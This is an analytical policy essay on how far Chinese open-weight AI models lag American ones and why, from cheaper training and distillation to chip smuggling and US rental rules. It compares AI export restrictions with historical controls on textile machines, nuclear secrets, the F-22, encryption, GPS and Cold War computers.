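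Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the comparison supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos. Independent testers agree that GLM-5.3 is strong but see a larger gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open models on Epoch AI's hacking index. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

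GLM-5.3's skills have practical uses for criminals. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the model studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

Kimi K3.1 Pro made an even bigger jump. It scored 81% on a hacking test, up from 33% for Kimi K3, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse, and without that step the score was 90.5%. So a follower may be able to copy a dangerous ability but choose to publish a weaker version.

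Followers are sometimes less far behind in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as a model from December but as good at hacking as one from February. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most models of 2025. But GLM-5.2 had not matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has seen. After a jump like that, the lag grows until followers catch up. AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities, so they do not show how quickly followers could match American models in biology.

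A lag of several months still helps cyber defenders. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. The same lag would do much less to keep a Norwegian engineering firm behind its American rivals, since the firm could switch to a Chinese model within a year.

### What lets followers keep up

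Part of the explanation is that training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that better algorithms allow more developers to afford a given level of ability, and allow developers who already had the most compute to go further with it. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others reach them later.

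Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion to train this year. If algorithms keep halving the compute needed every eight months and chip prices stay the same, an equally good model will cost about $350 million next year, so a developer with $400 million can build it. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At that rate, the leader will spend $2 billion to $3.5 billion next year. With the better algorithms, that will buy training equivalent to $5.7 billion to $9.9 billion worth this year.

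On these numbers, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would always be 12 to 16 months behind, because the leader's training was worth a tenth as much that long ago. Some followers do better. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the computing operations OpenAI used for GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 was within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5 came out. Unless the estimate is badly wrong, something besides more efficient algorithms must be helping.

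Followers also save money by not having to find out what works. The newsletter Interconnects attributes DeepSeek-R1 to its laboratory's very quick switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, after OpenAI had shown what they could do. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes Moonshot's later success to scaling up known methods with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. Some of those methods are public. In November, Z.ai and the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab each launched a looped transformer, a model that runs the same layers several times. The launches were three days apart, too close for either company to have copied the other, and both were probably building on the same published research. Staff who change employers can take unpublished methods with them, but nobody has measured how much this contributes.

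Distillation is the most disputed explanation for why Chinese models have narrowed the gap. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. Chinese officials had already defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in November. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

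Blocking accounts is unlikely to stop distillation. Willison describes an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers, apparently mostly in China, who pool access to American models and sell it at a discount. They get it through free trials, unprotected customer-service bots and sometimes stolen credit cards. Their customers want low prices or a way around regional bans, and some of them collect answers for distillation. The technology analyst Ben Thompson concludes that distillation is nearly impossible to stop because it consists of asking a model questions.

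In tests, Kimi K3 was far weaker at writing exploits than in general ability, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might be the reason. That would make sense if Moonshot had trained K3 on the answers of safeguarded American models, because those answers rarely include working attacks. But Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Fable 5.1 and Astra on the Intelligence Index. Moonshot could not have done that just by copying either model, though it could have combined what it learned from several.

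Chinese developers also rent American chips in foreign data centres, and some buy them from smugglers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites one network, since broken up by the US Justice Department, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

### What could lengthen the lag

The American chip rule of November 2026 is aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to these companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent such chips at all.

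Slower releases would hurt foreign users even if every new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose Moonshot's models are two months behind when they come out. With a release every six months, the lag grows to eight months before the next model arrives, and averages five. With a release every twelve months, it grows to fourteen and averages eight. Other Chinese developers would fill some of the gap with their own releases, but the rule applies to them too. The forecast came from a company with an interest in seeing the rule relaxed, and it assumes Moonshot can't find enough domestic or smuggled chips.

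Rising costs could have a similar effect. If frontier training costs two to three and a half times as much each year, a follower whose budget only doubles will usually fall further behind. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-run gap as more a question of economics than of skill, since developers need revenue to pay for further training. It also predicts that closed laboratories will gain from training continuously on their users' feedback. Moonshot can train on feedback from people who use its own service, but it gets none from a bank that runs a downloaded copy of the model on the bank's machines.

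### Whether the fallback will stay open

Chinese developers have begun to attach conditions to their best models. Moonshot let almost anyone use Kimi K2 and asked only very large businesses to display its name. For Kimi K3, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its corporate group earns more than $20 million over twelve months. A bank in Nairobi can run Kimi K3 for its own staff without such an agreement, but if it rents the model from a large European cloud company, that company needs one.

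Some companies release their models' weights late or not at all, and a company has less reason to release those of its best model once it thinks it has caught up. Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 in November as a hosted model and promised to release the weights only after "necessary safety hardening". Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max in May, then decided in July to publish those of Qwen 3.8 Max. In mid-November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, again without weights, according to Bloomberg.

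Willison repeats Thompson's theory that Alibaba changed its mind in July because of a speech in which Xi Jinping called for "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". If so, access to Chinese models depends partly on China's government, which might decide that the country's best models are strategic assets and limit foreign access to them, much as the US government did in June. Governments that build their own models on Chinese weights, as Rio de Janeiro's city government did, would then have to keep improving an ageing base.

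The US government could also restrict this fallback. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be looking for ways to regulate open models as they became nearly as capable as closed ones. Mozilla wrote in September that officials had debated a ban and decided against it. A ban could not recall copies already downloaded abroad, but it could stop American cloud companies from running Chinese models for foreign customers. Many of those customers would need this service because the models are so large; the weights of Kimi K3 alone take up 1.56 terabytes.

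Smaller models offer some protection, because a clinic or a small firm could keep one whatever the Chinese or US government decided. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B can run on a good laptop, and in August it scored one point below GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. But if nobody published a better model, the one they had kept would fall another 14 points behind on Epoch AI's index every year at the current pace.

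## Earlier attempts to keep a technology at home

The best open-weight AI models are months behind the leading American ones. For most of the past two centuries, new technologies took decades to reach the average country, even when no government tried to keep them at home. A few of the governments that did try gained extra years, and how many depended mostly on how hard the technology was to copy.

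### How slowly technologies spread on their own

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies, from steamships and telegraphs to personal computers, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention. The median was lower, at 35 years, because some very long delays pulled up the average. The final version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) puts the average at 45 years.

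The adoption dates are estimates based on yearly figures, such as the tonnage of steamships, rather than records of the first steamship or telephone in each country. Each date comes from the shape of the curve, after allowing for the country's income. Use of a new technology grows very fast at first and then more slowly, so a curve that is still bending sharply points to more recent adoption than a flatter one. For powered merchant ships, which go back to an American patent of 1788, the estimated dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Japan had some steamships well before 1901, so the dates describe the general pattern of use. The method gave plausible and precise dates for only 836 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data.

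Countries adopted newer technologies sooner. The average lag between invention and adoption was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was much the same before and after 1950, so it began long before the internet.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, ranging from 117 years for spindles, the spinning parts of textile machines, to two years for 4G mobile networks. The averages for recent technologies probably understate the lag slightly, because they leave out countries that have not yet adopted the technology.

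A country can also adopt a technology early but use it very little. *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. A bank in Nairobi can open an account for a new AI model on launch day, which removes nearly all of the delay in adoption, but it may still use the model much less than a bank in Chicago does.

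### Britain's textile machines

Britain tried to keep its industrial machinery at home for almost 150 years. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against exporting machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. A 1749 law made it a crime to entice any British manufacturing worker to move abroad. By the late eighteenth century, according to an official notice in The Gazette, the law banned the export of machines and tools for making cotton, steel or iron goods, along with their spare parts, models and plans. Anyone who successfully sued an offender received half the money forfeited.

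Americans got hold of some machines anyway but could not use them. A spinning mule, then one of the most advanced spinning machines, reached Philadelphia in 1783, and the man who tried to assemble it failed. In Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown and his partners bought machines based on a design by the English inventor Richard Arkwright but could not get them to work either, according to the New England Historical Society's *Flashback Photo Sam Slater Wildly Successful Startup 1790*.

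Samuel Slater had risen from apprentice to overseer in an English mill that used Arkwright's system, so he knew how to run such machines. He read in a newspaper that Pennsylvania was paying rewards for textile technology, memorised the details of Arkwright's spinning frame and sailed for America in 1789 disguised as a farmer. That December he wrote to Brown to offer his services. A year later he started the first permanent American cotton-spinning mill, staffed by nine children aged 7 to 12, according to the National Park Service's *Lowell, Story of an Industrial City*. Workers he trained built other mills, and by about 1810 the country had 61.

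Arkwright's frame dated from 1769, so Britain's lead over the United States in this kind of spinning lasted about 21 years. It is hard to tell how much of that time the laws added. The failures in Philadelphia and Rhode Island suggest that Americans mainly lacked people with experience, and the ban on emigration presumably kept some of those people in Britain. But customs officers could not detect what Slater had memorized. *The Industrial Revolution in the United States* (Rosenbloom, 2025) stresses that American manufacturers also adapted British methods to their own resources and economy.

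Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824, but kept the ban on exporting many machines and allowed the Board of Trade, the government's commerce department, to license exceptions. Jeremy (1977) concludes in *Damming the Flood* that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. When William Gladstone asked the House of Commons to repeal the remaining restrictions in August 1843, he quoted a customs official who had called the law ineffective in 1824 and still thought so in 1841. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, smugglers took machines apart and sent the pieces separately. If officers seized some of the pieces, the owner could buy them back for almost nothing, because hardly anyone else wanted them, and then export them. The list of banned goods still named old, clumsy machines and often omitted new ones.

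Gladstone also calculated that the ban raised a foreign competitor's costs by only a quarter to a half of one percent. Foreign manufacturers paid 20–30% more than British ones for an equally good machine, but after transport and import duty, buying British machines legally would save them only 5–10%. Opponents of repeal had themselves estimated that machinery made up no more than 5% of the value of the finished goods.

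Britain's ban had helped to create a rival industry. Belgium's machine exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was an unusually speculative year. Gladstone told the House about an Italian buyer who had wanted English machines for Sardinia but ordered Belgian ones because of the ban. In Zurich, makers of cotton machinery had given up once Britain relaxed its rules and English competition arrived. Gladstone also disliked letting officials decide on licences, because some applicants thought they needed a trusted friend to handle their applications. American companies had a similar problem in 2026 when they wanted a place on the government's lists of approved users for restricted AI models.

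Charles Hindley, a member of Parliament who opposed the repeal, thought Britain could enforce the ban if it wanted to, by requiring machine makers to report every machine they built, since workers and neighbours always knew when an order was going abroad. The idea was reasonable and resembles proposals to track AI chips, but it would have come too late to stop Belgium, which already built its own machines.

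Fink and colleagues' figure for spindles also suggests that the ban was not the main obstacle for most countries. They date the invention to 1779, which puts the average country's adoption around 1896, more than fifty years after Britain lifted the ban. Countries that could legally buy the machines still lacked mills, skilled workers or money.

### The atomic bomb

Britain was itself subject to a ban after the Second World War. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States had pooled their resources to build an atomic bomb, and British scientists joined the American-led Manhattan Project. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. McMahon's original bill had offered the prospect of some scientific exchange with other countries. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear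 Cooperation* explains that the final law barred sharing "restricted data", which included civilian as well as military information.

The law took effect on 1 January 1947 and cut off Britain and Canada. According to the UK Defence Journal, the law effectively confirmed that the Quebec Agreement had bound only the Roosevelt administration. An ally that relies on a president's promise of access to AI models is in the same position, because a later president or Congress can withdraw that access.

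The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Its scientists were very capable, and spies inside the Manhattan Project had sent them designs during the war, before the McMahon Act. One of those spies, Klaus Fuchs, had come to the project with the British team, and his arrest in 1950 gave Americans who distrusted British security a strong argument against sharing more.

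Britain, which obeyed the rules, tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Its scientists already had much of the necessary knowledge from taking part in the wartime work, but the country had to build its own plants and pay for research that the Americans had already done. Christopher Hinton, an engineer on the British programme, said one advantage of the act was that it would make the British think for themselves. Britain also had a hydrogen bomb by 1958.

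On 3 July 1958 the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which again allowed them to exchange secret information, including on weapon design and manufacture. Baylis writes that many American scientists, officials and politicians had come to share President Eisenhower's view that the McMahon Act was a mistake. It had deprived the United States of nearly twelve years of close cooperation with its ally and had not stopped Britain from getting the bomb. Britain regained access to the information after showing that it could manage without it, which presumably made refusal seem pointless. Some historians argue that Britain then became dependent on American technology and planning for its bomb.

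Denial looks more successful if the aim was to keep the bomb from most of the world, since only about ten countries have ever built one. The main reasons are the difficulty of making enriched uranium or plutonium, a treaty that most countries have signed, and American protection for allies such as Norway and Japan. The secrecy of the McMahon Act could not have kept the number so low by itself.

### The F-22 fighter

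The United States has never exported the F-22 Raptor, a stealth fighter. For at least a decade from 1998, every annual defence spending law included a ban on foreign sales, called the Obey amendment after Representative David Obey, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raptor Roulette*. The ban applied even to close allies, including Australia, Israel and Japan, which all expressed interest in buying the aircraft.

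Opponents of selling the F-22 fighter to Japan feared that the technology would spread and the region would become less stable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Potential F-22 Raptor Export to Japan* (2009). Supporters expected more work for American industry and closer cooperation with the Japanese air force. House members who controlled defence spending approved foreign sales of the aircraft in one version of the 2007 budget, but House and Senate negotiators removed the provision.

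Even without the law, Japan would have had trouble getting the F-22. *On F-22s for Japan*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that General Norton Schwartz, then head of the US Air Force, said the aircraft "was not designed from the outset to be exported" and that making a version safe to sell would be very expensive. He also doubted that the factory would still be building F-22s by the time Congress had changed the law and engineers had modified the aircraft for export.

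The F-22 production line closed after building 195 aircraft, including 18 for testing and development, although Air Force leaders had wanted at least 381 for service (Gertler, 2013, *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program*). Congressman Neil Abercrombie had suggested that foreign orders might lower the cost of each plane. They might also have kept the line open longer, though the expense of an export version would have used up some of the savings. Once the line had closed, allowing exports would have been expensive, so the ban, which Congress had renewed each year, became permanent in practice.

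Allies such as Australia, Israel and Japan bought the F-35 instead, a newer stealth fighter that the United States designed for export from the start. This made the F-22 export ban much easier to sustain, because governments that had wanted the F-22 could buy another very good American fighter and had less reason to build their own.

China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the American F-22. Outsiders cannot measure exactly how good the J-20 is, but if it is still inferior to the F-22, the American lead has lasted more than twenty years.

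### Why some copies came quickly

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt a military innovation, a country needs enough money to buy or build it and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. If the price is too high, a country may look for an alternative, such as an alliance with a state that has the weapon. If the reorganisation is too difficult, even rich countries may fail to adopt the innovation.

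A cotton mill was relatively cheap, and one experienced man could organise it, so Americans copied it quickly once Slater arrived. The atomic bomb was enormously expensive, but a determined government could set up a new organisation to build it. This helps explain why the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb within eight years of the first American test, while most countries never tried. Cost and organisation explain the case of the F-22 less well, because by the 2010s China had plenty of money and a large air force that already knew how to use fighters.

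Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become much harder to imitate. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought*. A modern fighter is far more complex, and all its parts have to work together under extreme conditions. According to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), a 0.1% chance of engine failure would be unacceptable in an F-35, which has only one engine. China has had trouble with engines, aerospace software and stealth.

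Stolen plans do not solve these problems, because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit: engineers acquire it through practice and can't fully explain it in documents. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." The Philadelphia mule shows that this was already partly true in 1783. But one immigrant could supply the missing knowledge about spinning, whereas the knowledge needed to build a jet engine is spread over thousands of people in many companies.

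One objection is that Gilli and Gilli give too little credit to the law. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) argues that export controls and intellectual property rules probably keep countries such as China from acquiring important parts of the industrial base they would need. The arms trade, however, spreads advanced technology legally. If the objection is right, a ban is most effective when it covers the tools and components needed to make a difficult product, because a rival then has to recreate a whole industry.

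The copy also has to be good enough for its purpose. A crude atomic bomb still frightens an enemy, and a slightly slower spinning frame still makes yarn that people will buy, but a fighter that is slightly easier to see on radar may be shot down first.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A ban on AI models could cover the model itself, the chips it runs on or the service a customer uses. The table compares these three with the older technologies.

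| Technology | What outsiders can learn or steal | What they must still provide | What the supplier can stop after a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machine | The design and the skill of running it | A workshop and a mill | Nothing |
| Atomic bomb | Designs and test results | Uranium or plutonium plants | Nothing, as nobody sold bombs |
| Stealth fighter | Plans and some software | Engine, materials and software industries | Spare parts and updates |
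| Hosted AI model | Published methods, the model's answers or, after a theft, its weights | Chips, and a training team if they lack the weights | The whole service, immediately |
| Open-weight AI model | The complete model | Chips to run it | Only later versions |

AI models have so far been easier to imitate than fighter jets, partly because an imperfect copy is still useful. A model that gets one answer in a hundred wrong can still help a Norwegian engineer who checks its work, but a jet engine that fails once in a thousand flights is useless to an air force. If someone stole a model's weights, the copy would be exact, and nobody would have to work out how to assemble it, as the mechanic in Philadelphia had to.

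Advanced chips are much more like the F-22. Making them depends on a long chain of specialised companies and on skills that engineers learn on the job. If Gilli and Gilli are right, American controls on chips and on the machines that make them should hold back followers for longer than secrecy about models does. The comparison with Slater fails because an AI follower still needs many of these chips. Slater could start an industry with what he remembered and a small workforce, but an engineer who left OpenAI for Nairobi could not train a frontier model there without a vast data centre.

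Britain sold cloth and yarn to the world while keeping the machines at home, much as Anthropic sells answers and keeps the weights. The export control on weights that the Biden administration wrote in 2025 corresponds to Britain's machinery ban. The order of June 2026 went further and stopped sales of the answers as well. Gladstone warned that the argument for banning machinery exports would also justify banning yarn exports, because foreign weavers used British yarn to compete with British cloth. American officials could make the same case against selling answers that help foreign firms compete or train rival models.

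The atomic bomb is a poor guide to AI models on general sale, because the US government owned the project and had no customers to lose. It is a better guide to models that a laboratory keeps for internal use or shares only with security agencies. Even for those models the comparison is limited, because a bomb keeps most of its value as a deterrent for decades, while a bank defending itself with a two-year-old model may be helpless against attackers who have a new one. A delay in access that seemed short in the nuclear case could therefore be very serious in AI.

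The United States kept the F-22 for itself and sold allies the F-35, a good substitute, and it might do the same with AI. Making a substitute would be cheaper with software, since changing a model's safeguards costs less than redesigning an aircraft. But the United States was the F-22's only buyer, and the manufacturer could do without foreign orders, whereas Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue abroad. Allies could also plan to fly F-35s for decades, while a substitute AI model may be out of date within a year.

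Under every earlier ban, foreigners kept what they already had. A Belgian mill with a smuggled English machine could keep spinning whatever Parliament decided. An air force that lost American support for its F-35s could keep flying them at first, though it would run short of spare parts over time. A hospital in Lyon that depends on a hosted model can lose it within hours, as customers found in June 2026. Belgium's machine makers and Britain's bomb designers had years to build a replacement while they managed without the foreign product, but the hospital would need its replacement ready before the ban.

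## Earlier technologies exported in weaker versions

The United States sold its allies the F-35 instead of the F-22. It made similar compromises over encryption software, satellite navigation and fast computers, letting most foreigners have a weaker or older version. These are the closest precedents for the graded AI exports predicted in Chicago Policy Review, and the United States later changed or dropped all of them. By 2002, American firms needed no individual licence to sell China computers almost a thousand times as fast as the slowest machines the government had classed as supercomputers ten years earlier.

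### Encryption with short keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. A 40-bit key consists of 40 bits, each a 0 or a 1, so it has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. An eavesdropper with no better method has to try them one by one, and each extra bit doubles the work. With 88 more bits, a 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸ times as long to search fully, or about 310 trillion trillion times.

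*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) estimates that a personal computer of 1992 could find a 40-bit key in about a month. The same computer would have needed about 5,500 years to find a 56-bit key and 26 trillion trillion years to find a 128-bit one. If computers double in speed every 18 months, each extra bit keeps a message safe for another 18 months, so a 128-bit key keeps it safe 132 years longer than a 40-bit key.

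Until the 1990s the US government classed all encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a licence for each sale and had to name the final customer, which companies selling software through shops often couldn't do. In 1992 the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Such encryption was too weak for many businesses, because a competitor willing to wait a month could read their product plans. Yet if enough people had used it, American spies would have found it much harder to decide, in the fraction of a second they had, whether an intercepted message was worth recording.

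Many Americans ended up with the weak version as well. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and building two versions that had to work together was expensive. A stronger domestic version would also have shown foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Diffie and Landau think the government came to use the controls at least as much for their effect at home as abroad.

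Netscape released its early web browser in two versions, one with 40-bit encryption and a stronger one with 128-bit encryption. It could not keep the stronger version in the United States, according to a book published by Packt. People copied it to European download sites, and others wrote software that turned on the 128-bit encryption already present in the weaker version.

Foreign companies also sold strong encryption. Computerwoche's *Porn out, encryption in* mentions BestCrypt, from Finland, and a 128-bit product from a Moscow firm that the American company Sun Microsystems planned to add to its range. RSA bought a Japanese company in late 1997 to form a subsidiary outside the American rules. CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* says that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the restrictions ended, after which the Americans won. The timing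 is consistent with the restrictions having held American companies back, but their many other advantages could also explain why they won.

The government loosened its export controls on encryption in stages. In late 1996 it offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems from which officials could recover the keys. In September 1998 it eased the limits on 56-bit exports, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption, which seemed to cost no more to build or run. Members of Congress had been trying to loosen the controls since 1996, and in 1999 one of their bills passed all five committees that had to consider it. Before the full House voted, Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would change the rules itself.

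From 14 January 2000, US companies could export mass-market encryption products with keys of any length after a single government review, which was supposed to take no more than 30 days. Officials kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and over equipment for large communications networks. The European Union removed its controls on encryption exports to close partners that June, and the United States did the same within weeks.

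Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to the internet, which created demand for secure online commerce and made software harder to control. Programmers around the world were also collaborating on free software, so there was often no single manufacturer to regulate. Even the US military had a reason to want looser rules, because it hoped to save money by buying ordinary commercial software with good encryption.

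Court cases added to the pressure but did not settle the law. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, claimed a free-speech right to publish encryption code online and won in a federal district court and an appeals court. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the new rules came before the rehearing, and the government persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the June 2026 order also ended without a ruling.

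The short keys were still causing security failures fifteen years later. Many web servers and browsers still supported the old export versions, presumably because nobody had thought them worth removing. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, in which someone who intercepted the first messages between a browser and a website could make them use an export-strength key. This key had 512 bits, but it was for a different kind of encryption, which can be broken by factoring a large number instead of trying every key. The researchers did this in about seven hours, using about $100 of rented computing. A related attack, Logjam, followed in May. Both attacks put Americans at risk as well as the foreigners for whom the government had required short keys.

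### A blurred satellite signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) consists of American military satellites whose signals anyone can receive. On 25 March 1990, under a policy called Selective Availability, the US government began degrading the public signal with errors that its own forces could remove. A civilian receiver was then accurate to within about 100 metres 95% of the time, according to the government's *GPS SA Event Talking Points*. The first test satellites had lacked this feature, so the public had a good signal before the government restricted it.

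Selective Availability deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. At a station in Kentucky, 95% of positions fell within 45 metres of the true location with it on and within 6.3 metres with it off, according to *Data From the First Week*. A rescue team looking for a hiker would therefore have had to search about 51 times as much ground with the degraded signal.

American civilians got the same degraded GPS signal as everyone else, because the government could not do this for one region alone. Near American coasts, the US Coast Guard used receivers at known locations to measure the error and broadcast corrections, which let ships fix their positions to within 1 to 3 metres. The military stopped degrading the signal from September 1990 to July 1991 for the Gulf War, when many American soldiers were carrying civilian receivers.

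President Clinton ended Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals, at midnight on 1 May 2000. Since 1996 he had planned to end it by 2006. *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000) promised civilians up to ten times better accuracy, and existing receivers improved immediately without modification. The stated aim was to serve civil and commercial users better. Some people had other explanations, including a wish to help Gore's presidential campaign, according to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000). The military was also developing ways to deny the signal to enemies in a particular region, so it had less need to degrade the signal everywhere.

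Russia, the European Union and China built their own systems anyway, but judging by the dates, poor accuracy was probably not the main reason. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite of its military system, GLONASS, in 1982, eight years before Selective Availability began. China launched its first BeiDou satellites in late 2000, and European governments approved Galileo in 2002. Both projects had been planned for years, but their backers went ahead even though the American signal had already become accurate.

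Russia, China and Europe also had reasons beyond accuracy to want their own navigation systems. The Russian and Chinese armed forces could hardly rely on American military satellites in a war with the United States, and European governments did not want their transport and industry to depend on a system that a foreign military controlled. In 2003 the US government promised to keep GPS available to civilians even during conflicts, but said that it could still prevent "hostile use" in a war zone, according to its page *Selective Availability*. In 2007 it decided to buy future satellites without the ability to degrade the civilian signal. Europe and China continued with their own systems. Europe's Galileo began its first services in 2016, and China's BeiDou covered the whole world by 2020.

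### Slower computers for the Soviet bloc

The United States restricted computer exports jointly with its allies. In 1949 they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and nearly all of NATO, and they could block one another's sales to the bloc.

CoCom's members sold some computers to the East. Partly to keep Britain in the group, the United States let it sell slower computers there but strictly controlled faster ones, according to Cain's *Computers and the Cold War*. In the 1970s, Western inspectors based in the Soviet Union checked some of the computers after delivery. If a machine was more powerful than the two sides had agreed, the inspectors could reduce its power on the spot, according to Leese's *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (2023).

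The personal computers that could legally be exported to the Soviet bloc were a few years old. In December 1984 the rules still restricted IBM's PC-AT, a new and fairly powerful office machine, according to *Computer Export Rules Due*. CoCom allowed sales of computers in that class to the Soviet bloc in August 1989, according to Compute!'s *PC Glasnost* (1989), so Soviet buyers had to wait about five years to buy one legally.

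The Soviet Union copied Western designs but did not catch up. Time reported that its most advanced computers in general use in the 1970s were close copies of an IBM series from 1964, and that even its newest machines were ten to twenty times slower than Western ones of the time. Leese argues that Soviet leaders cut back their own computer development because the West seemed willing to sell them machines. If he is right, selling a weaker version did more to prevent a rival industry than a complete ban would have.

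Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, conclude that CoCom worked despite constant smuggling. In the worst case, a Japanese and a Norwegian company supplied machine tools in the early 1980s that helped make Soviet submarines quieter. The controls were only one reason Soviet computing lagged, however, because the Soviet Union also made poor use of the technology it obtained. A truck factory, military plants and the state tourism agency might all compete for the same IBM computer.

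### A limit that had to keep rising

By the early 1980s Japan was also making very fast computers. In 1984 the United States persuaded Japan, its main rival in the field, to help control their export. The two governments at first kept a list of about ten machines, then in 1991 defined a supercomputer as any computer capable of at least 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1993 the United States wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500.

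Manufacturers pressed hardest for higher limits, because their ordinary products kept exceeding the old ones. In January 1993, the lower limit that applied to everyday computers was 12.5 MTOPS, about the speed of a common office machine. Washington Monthly reported that new chips due that year would reach 200 MTOPS. More than a third of the industry's $30 billion of overseas sales in 1992 had required licences. An employee at a company that made computers for film effects challenged the newly elected Clinton about the rules, because the company's desktop machines now counted as supercomputers.

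In *Building on the Basics* (1995), Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart proposed a method for setting the speed above which computer exports would be controlled. The lowest sensible limit was the speed of computers already made and sold by too many firms for any government to control. The highest was the speed needed for the least demanding military task that those computers could not do. If the lower bound rose above the upper one, the policy no longer had a purpose. In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and expected it to exceed 16,000 before 2000. Important military uses began at about 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS, so they expected the range of useful limits to shrink soon. They recommended reviewing the limit at least once a year.

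From 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while countries such as Iran could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third tier. The table shows the fastest computer that a civilian buyer in that tier could get without an individual licence. The figures are from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

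| Date of decision | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

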